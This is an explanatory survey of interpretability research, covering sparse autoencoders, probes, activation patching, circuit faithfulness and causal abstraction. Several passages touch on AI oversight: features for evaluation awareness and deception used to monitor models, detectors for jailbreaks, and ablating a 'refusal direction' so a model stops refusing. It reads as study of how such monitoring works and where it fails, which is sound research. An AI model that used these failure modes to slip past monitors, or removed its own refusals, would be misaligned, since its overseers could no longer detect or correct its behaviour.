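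The labels given to features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a random network may well be accurate. A random network still gives the word "Monday" a similar activation each time, so the autoencoder can learn a "Monday" feature, and a language model can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, the labels' scores fell to about chance.

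The features of random and trained networks did differ. The random networks' features were mostly active on one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Label scores don't measure this difference. They can confirm that a feature tracks something describable in the text, but the network may have produced that feature without learning anything.

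The overlap isn't universal. Trained networks had a clearer advantage among the smaller Pythia models, and they also did better in earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess-playing models.

### Different seeds, different features

If a network had one true set of features and SAEs reliably found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations would learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one, maximizing the pairs' similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

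By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. So a single training run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

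SAEs with the original ReLU design agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Yet TopK SAEs recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, since two runs can produce the same error.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

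Ghosh and colleagues also cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the disagreement seem less serious. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that varied between seeds contributed little to reconstruction and lay in small subspaces that every run found. The runs would then find the same plane, for example, but use different axes for it. That would reassure someone studying the whole subspace, but not someone interpreting a single feature.

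### Absorption

A feature that looks easy to interpret can be inactive on some inputs it appears to represent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

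Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but it had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction. The network was using "starts with S", but the SAE had absorbed it into the feature for "short".

The penalty on active features encourages an SAE to turn off a general feature when a more specific one can represent the same information. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + t. An SAE can reconstruct it with two features, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or equally well with a single feature along s + t at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can turn off the "starts with S" feature for this word without losing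 reconstruction accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Looking at the passages that activate a feature most strongly won't reveal absorption, because those passages don't include the cases the feature misses. A "deception" feature used as an alarm might therefore miss the kinds of deception that have their own, more specific features.

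### Is there one correct dictionary?

As an SAE's dictionary gets bigger, its features tend to split. For example, a smaller SAE may use one feature for words that start with L, while a larger one may use separate features for capital and lower-case L, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues questioned whether there is one complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary, and it broke many of them into parts. For example, it split an "Einstein" feature into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If a larger SAE can split features and a meta-SAE can break them down, it's hard to see why any one dictionary should contain the network's own features.

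*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best reply so far. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, and proves that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for every atomic feature will learn the most common ones, while larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. The long-tailed synthetic data showed a similar pattern. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes can differ a great deal even though each finds some of the atomic features.

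One test of the theory used TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in even larger dictionaries, and some did. The best feature for text starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, so limiting the number of active features too strictly may cause much of the splitting.

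These results are compatible with the disagreement between seeds. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or around 2% of the largest dictionary. These features tend to be common, and Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features were often shared by every seed. It is much less certain whether rare features are stable. Features could also persist because of regularities in the text, whether or not the network uses them. The theory still needs testing on the token-by-token activations of language models.

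### Can the benchmarks rank SAEs?

Better SAE designs might solve some of these problems, but researchers need reliable benchmarks to recognise a better design. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests. It reran the tests on one SAE with different random seeds, checked whether scores improved as SAEs trained, and compared scores with the true quality of SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features.

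Two of the measures did badly:

- **Targeted probe perturbation** ablates the features most associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks that this damages a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones.
- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a probe on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men, and checks whether ablating the features for gender removes the bias. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

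When these tests ablated 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these tests.

Sparse probing did better, with scores that correlated with the quality of the directions at 0.48 to 0.87 for most kinds of task. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure overall. But sparse probing was too easy for good SAEs. In one version, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check label scores or causal editing in this way because both need real text.

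Chanin also calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real. For sparse probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, so the 0.03 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder could easily be noise. For label scores, the threshold was 0.016, so the 0.03 gap in those scores is probably real, though small. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different SAEs, though both were for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

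The benchmarks are least helpful for comparing similar designs. Among four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences clearly larger than the noise. Four of those 7 measured reconstruction, and scores of that kind failed to separate good dictionaries from bad ones in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test. When a paper reports a slightly better SAE from a single training run, the improvement may be due only to the random seed.

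### The case for using SAEs anyway

Some failures have identifiable causes that better training can address. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether features of TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. As k rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active fell from 65% to 50%, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

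TopK keeps only the highest-ranked features, so a small change in wording can push a feature below the cutoff. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. An extra training term can keep the original text's features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. Adding it raised the survival of rare features by about 9 percentage points and only slightly worsened reconstruction. Some features should drop out, such as one that stands for a particular word that the paraphrase removes.

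This result is hard to combine with Peng and colleagues' finding that allowing more active features brings back general ones. There may be no value of k that suits both rare and general features.

The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for. When the concept is already known and labelled examples exist, a probe is often the better tool. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE matched the linear probes. But an SAE can be useful for discovery without finding the one correct dictionary, because researchers can check its suggestions in other ways. Even a feature that appears with just one seed can be a useful lead.

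Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe how the company's researchers find conversations in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which features are active, such as features for distress or awareness of being evaluated. They then use these features to monitor other conversations or guide further analysis. The main difficulty is that even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

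One experiment averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE, to reduce the volume of data. In one test conversation, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. An ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

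Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less specific, and the judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with them, compared with 95% with the ordinary features. Both tests compare the features with the text of the conversation, so neither shows whether the model used the features to produce its answer.

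## Sparse autoencoders on data they were not trained on

Researchers often label SAE features using passages from a single collection of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about this practice, based on individual neurons in BERT's final layer. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each collection. Those from the question site Quora asked what particular songs meant, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

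Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were made of randomly chosen sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern is little evidence that a direction represents anything in the network.

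Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences in a dataset that are furthest along any direction, even a random one, therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other. The researchers recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

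### Refusal in web text and in chats

An SAE's training data also affect which features it learns. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. The settings were otherwise identical, with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens each. The SAEs transferred fairly well by the usual measure, variance explained. Each explained about 81% on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other kind.

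The two SAEs differed much more on refusal. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, whose removal stops a model from refusing. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. Ablating the chat SAE's closest feature also prevented refusals slightly better than ablating the refusal direction itself. The web-text SAE's closest feature worked less well and was often active on words like "bomb" rather than at the end of a harmful request.

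The likely reason is that web text contains many harmful words but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little from a feature for such instructions. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

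These results come from one small model, with one SAE for each combination. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random seed can change many features, so some of the difference could be due to chance. However, another SAE trained only on the users' side of the chats also beat the web-text SAE on many of the tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

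Researchers had some reason to hope that SAE features would make better detectors than ordinary probes on new data. A detector that uses only a few features has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses every dimension of an activation.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and other kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

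An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted examples. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it was almost perfect on held-out examples of the same kind but clearly worse on the shifted ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed about half of the gap, which is consistent with the refusal results.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes scored only 0.002 lower on held-out data, but 0.048 lower on the shifted data. So the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on the shifted data.

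This comparison was hard for SAEs to win because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. SAE features had also revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and the researchers removed this clue before training any of the probes, which helped the linear probes. Even so, they had expected SAE probes to transfer better than linear ones, but found the opposite. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained failures.

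Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison using 113 datasets. Their SAE probes applied logistic regression to the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For eight of the tasks, they made or found test sets that differed from the training data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these test sets, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations.

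The researchers also tested whether SAEs help in other difficult conditions. They simulated a practitioner who chooses whichever of five ordinary probing methods does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve performance on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had published a few months earlier.

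One failure had a clear cause. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. The label was too broad, and nobody could have discovered this by testing only on English. They also tried removing features that a language model classified as irrelevant, but on the tasks where this helped, it recovered only a little of the lost performance. So most of the loss seems to come from the relevant features, which don't cover the new inputs.

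Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, got more mixed results with a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information available. They selected features in Gemma 2 using questions about short passages. On held-out questions of this kind, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On new kinds of question, neither method was consistently better:

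- On equations, some of which contained unknown variables, several features and the linear probe all did well.
- On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.
- On questions about people who might or might not be celebrities, a few features did well and the linear probe did badly.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched again using labels from each new dataset, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each one. They conclude that good features exist and that the standard search fails to find them. But these features often differed from those selected on the original questions. Some may have fitted their dataset only by chance, as with Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, so the SAE may have no general feature for answerability.

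### A geometric explanation

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a general cause for SAE failures on new data. On any one kind of text, activations lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and an SAE trained on that text learns to cover them. Another kind of text has different main directions, so the SAE's dictionary no longer aligns with the activations.

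To make this precise, let h be an activation and let M = E[hhᵀ], the matrix whose entries are the average products of each pair of numbers in h. The r eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues span the "active subspace", where activations are largest on average. Let Π_ID be the matrix that projects onto this subspace for the training data, and Π_OOD the same for the new data. Let Π_dec be the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

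Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 when the two subspaces coincide and cannot exceed √(2r).

The paper's Proposition 1 limits how large a gap a given shift can cause. If the dictionary lines up exactly with the training data, so that Π_dec = Π_ID, then

Δ ≤ (2/γ_ID) ‖M_OOD − M_ID‖_F,

where γ_ID is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of M_ID and must be positive.

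Proposition 2 relates the gap to lost information. Let L(Π) be the projection loss, the average of ‖h − Πh‖² on the new data. No r-dimensional subspace has a lower loss than L(Π_OOD), and the excess satisfies

(γ_OOD/2) Δ² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_OOD) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ².

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_OOD, and γ_OOD is defined like γ_ID and must also be positive. The proof relies on the fact that Δ²/2 counts the main directions the dictionary misses, including partial misses. For each one, the dictionary covers a less important direction instead, which adds at least γ_OOD and at most λ₁ − λ_d to the error.

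The two-number network gives an example. In its training data a and b are always equal, so M_ID = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Suppose that in the new data they differ 80% of the time. The average of a × b is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so M_OOD = [[1, −0.6], [−0.6, 1]]. The eigenvalues are:

| Data | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 0 |
| New | 0.4 | 1.6 |

With r = 1, the dictionary covers the line through (1, 1), while the new data lie mostly along (1, −1). The projections onto these lines are ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]] and ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. They differ by 1 in both off-diagonal entries, so Δ = √2, the largest possible gap. The dictionary's projection loss is 1.6 and the best line's is 0.4, so the excess is 1.2. Both bounds also equal 1.2, because Δ²/2 = 1 and λ₁ − λ_d = γ_OOD = 1.2. The bounds always coincide for a line in two dimensions, but they can be far apart in a real network.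 Proposition 1 is looser even here, since its bound on the gap is 1.6√2, or about 2.26.

Measurements on real models support this account better for transcoders than for SAEs. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reads the input to part of a layer and reconstructs that part's output. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. The gap for a GPT-2 transcoder rose from 5.89 on training data to 9.79 on financial filings, while the gap for a GPT-2 SAE rose only from 9.76 to 10.98. The SAE's dictionary was already far from the active subspace on training data, so the change in data can't be the main cause of its gap.

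### Realigning the dictionary

Lim and colleagues use this account to adapt a dictionary without retraining it:

1. Collect activations on about 2,000 unlabelled prompts from the new data and calculate their active subspace.
2. Rotate the dictionary's main directions into that subspace, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least.
3. Refit the feature directions by regression, so that the existing feature strengths reconstruct the new activations as well as possible. Penalties discourage directions from leaving the subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary.

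Each step has an exact formula. The encoder stays the same, so every input activates the same features at the same strengths as before. For GPT-2 small, one run took 0.5 seconds and retraining took about 39 minutes. For Pythia 1.4B, one run took 2.9 seconds and retraining took about 4 hours. The run times don't include the search for good settings.

The main test was a version of comprehensiveness. It measures how much the score of the target token falls when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by the size of the change when all of them are removed. The results for SAEs were:

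| Model and new data | Original SAE | Retrained on new data | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recent web text | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, prompts that induce false answers | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 |
| Pythia, recent web text | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.677 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.946 |
| Pythia, prompts that induce false answers | 1.425 | 1.855 | 1.885 |

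Realignment matched or beat retraining while using far fewer resources. In all six cases, replacing the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions also damaged its predictions less after realignment than before. The gains were much smaller for a public SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

The evidence that the realigned dictionaries are more faithful is weaker. A faithfulness score above 1 means that removing 32 features lowers the target token's score more than removing every feature does, so a higher number isn't necessarily better. The test also starts from the SAE's reconstruction rather than the network's own activation. Realignment raised the Pythia SAE's faithfulness score from 1.438 to 1.508 even on held-out text from its training corpus, so some of the benefit may not come from correcting for distribution shift.

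Closing the gap doesn't guarantee a better comprehensiveness score either. For a GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts that induce false answers, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Rotating and refitting together left a gap of 1.59 but raised comprehensiveness to 0.96.

The two-number network shows how rotation can make reconstruction worse. After rotation, the feature for (1, 1) is still active on (1, 1), but its direction is now (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the reconstruction is wrong. No feature is active on (1, −1), as before. The projection loss falls from 1.6 to 0.4, but the actual squared error rises from 1.6 to 2.4. This happens because projection loss is calculated as if each feature could take whatever strength is needed, while the repair keeps the old strengths. The example is extreme because the two lines are at right angles. Rotation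 alone produced all three realigned GPT-2 scores in the table, using 512 of the 768 dimensions.

Because the repair keeps the feature strengths unchanged, it also can't fix the failed detectors. The "living room" feature would still be inactive on French text, and any probe that reads feature strengths would produce the same outputs as before. The web-text SAE would still lack a feature that is active only at the end of harmful requests.

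### Does a realigned feature keep its meaning?

A feature's label describes the inputs that activate it. Realignment doesn't change which inputs activate the feature, but it changes the feature's direction, and therefore what the feature contributes to the output. Lim and colleagues say that preserving activation strengths doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning or causal effects.

In one of their examples, GPT-2 should predict the word "American". Under the original dictionary, three features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities (a score of −0.55). After realignment, the same features at the same strengths favoured nationalities (+1.39). The researchers had picked the three features for their effect under the realigned dictionary, so the higher score is weak evidence of an improvement.

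In a fairer test, the features were chosen using only the original dictionary, three each for nationalities, first names and professions. These nine features mostly kept their roles. On new prompts, a feature's effect on words in its category kept the same sign in 93% to 96% of cases, and the effects before and after correlated at 0.86 to 0.93.

Rarer features may fare worse. For Pythia's SAE on the prompts that induce false answers, the chosen settings rotated all 65,536 features into a four-dimensional subspace. Refitting can then move a feature out of that subspace, but the formula does not correct a feature that was never active in the sample of about 2,000 activations. Its new direction lies entirely within the subspace, however distinctive the original was. A feature for an unusual behaviour could therefore keep its label and activations while its direction comes to represent something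 else.

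## Tests that intervene: patching, circuits and attribution graphs

A probe's accuracy or an SAE feature's label is evidence of correlation. To find out whether a network uses an activation, researchers have to change it. Amnesic probing does this by deleting a property. Activation patching makes a more controlled change, because it inserts a value that the network computed on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with an example:

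1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

In a transformer, the component is often an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. If the answer changes, the component can influence which landmark's location the model gives. If the answer doesn't change, the component may still matter in normal use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that other pathways can compensate when researchers disable one.

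### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to perform a particular task. The most studied one is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to a few groups of attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name and signal later heads not to attend to it. The later heads then copy the other name.

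To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect) × 100%.

Here M is the full model's score for each name and F is the score with only the circuit intact. Wang and colleagues' circuit got 87%.

The result depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points, of which the circuit contributes 3 and a component outside it contributes 1. The usual replacements are zero, the component's average over a set of reference prompts, and its value on one other prompt. With some invented values for these, the same circuit gets three different scores:

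| Replacement for the outside component | Its contribution | Preference for the right name | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Average over reference prompts | 1.4 | 4.4 | 110% |
| Value from another prompt | −1 | 2 | 50% |

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the GPT-2 circuit using other reasonable methods, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections and accounted for token positions, had a median score well over 100%, so the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

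The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the preferences first, which gave a lower score than averaging the percentages. As in this example, the average can be 100% even when the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

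They then looked at tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known. One computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection's activation to zero destroys the position information, so by that test the circuit needs the connection. But the circuit can do without it if the test is to replace the activation with its value from another input, because that changes nothing.

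Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these models. The answer key assumed that ablated parts were set to zero, while the methods replaced them with values from other inputs or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues made the key use the same ablation as the methods and had all three methods score connections, all three found exactly the right circuit. A circuit is therefore correct only relative to a choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the ablation to fit the question. For the GPT-2 circuit, zeros are suitable if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages if that mechanism is taken for granted. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with the variation between prompts, which they found even with the method fixed.

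### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the computation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its intermediate variables to part of the network's activations, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability that should help the field avoid "just-so" stories.

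For example, suppose a network sees four shapes and must answer "yes" if the two pairs are alike in the same way, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first computes L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair matches), then answers "yes" if L and R are equal. An interchange intervention tests whether the network also computes L:

1. Take a base input, such as circle, circle, square, star. L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
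2. Take a source input, such as circle, star, square, square. L is false and R is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. In the algorithm, replace the base input's L with the source input's. Both L and R are now false, so the algorithm predicts "yes".
4. Run the network on the base input, replacing the activations that supposedly hold L with those from the source input.
5. Count a success if the network answers "yes".

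This test is demanding because the network answers "no" for both inputs, so repeating either answer would fail. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed. At 100%, the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output for every swap tested.

Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns by gradient descent a rotation of the activations that makes the swaps succeed. This can find variables that patching single neurons would miss. But the search scores directions only by whether they produce the right output, regardless of whether the network normally uses them.

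### When an unused signal appears causal

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead. In a version of their example, a network has activations (a, b, c) and outputs a + 2c. Activation b always equals a but has no effect on the output, and c could affect the output but is always 0. So the network uses only a.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

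h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

Suppose the base run has activation (−1, −1, 0) and output −1, and the source run has activation (1, 1, 0) and output +1. The two activations differ by √2 along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (0, 1, 1) to the base activation. The new activation is (−1, 0, 1), and the output is −1 + 2 = +1.

| What the researcher patches | New activation | Output |
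|---|---|---|
| a | (1, −1, 0) | +1 |
| b | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| c | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| b and c together | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

The last patch works as well as patching a, although it never touches a. The difference between the runs comes from b, which does not affect the output, and the patch transfers this difference to c, which is normally inactive. Patching b and c together has no effect, which reveals the problem.

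Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that records which name came first, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference disappears on average:

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
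|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, patching the direction had a large effect, but most of it depended on a part of the direction that can't reach the output. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. A direction with a stronger effect existed even after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned.

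The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. For example, such an edit can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are nearly equivalent to patching along one direction, so they can also work by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

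### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They say that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that a method should be able to find them.

They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for the right name can also roughly halve without changing its answer, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to a signal, and that three with an effect this large would reliably change the answer.

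Wu and colleagues mainly object that the test for illusions can also reject a good direction. The test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and checks whether patching still works. In the three-number network, the output depends only on movement along (1, 0, 2). The part of a's direction that lies along this line is (0.2, 0, 0.4), and patching with only that part moves the output from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the full effect. So a looks like an illusion, even though it is the only number the network uses. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps two fifths of its effect, so it looks better than a. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the remaining part to length 1. In this network, both directions then keep their full effect, so the test can't distinguish them.

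The test does work if b and c form one component and a bypasses it, as information in the residual stream can bypass an MLP layer. Then c is the only part of the misleading direction connected to the output, and patching it has no effect. So calling the direction an illusion assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that rotating the activations in their example makes the misleading direction look like the real one. They defend the boundaries by arguing that attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work.

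Someone who concluded from the successful patch that the MLP layer carries the name signal would wrongly predict that replacing the whole layer's activation reduces the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which later layers must read from, and checking more than the effect on the output. Wu and colleagues recommend training and testing on many separate examples. They criticise the factual recall experiments because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it might only return the source's answer.

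### Many circuits that pass the same test

If a circuit or algorithm passes all these tests, another, incompatible one might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked this in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every circuit and ran each with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions succeeded every time. There were 159, including some for each algorithm.

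As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

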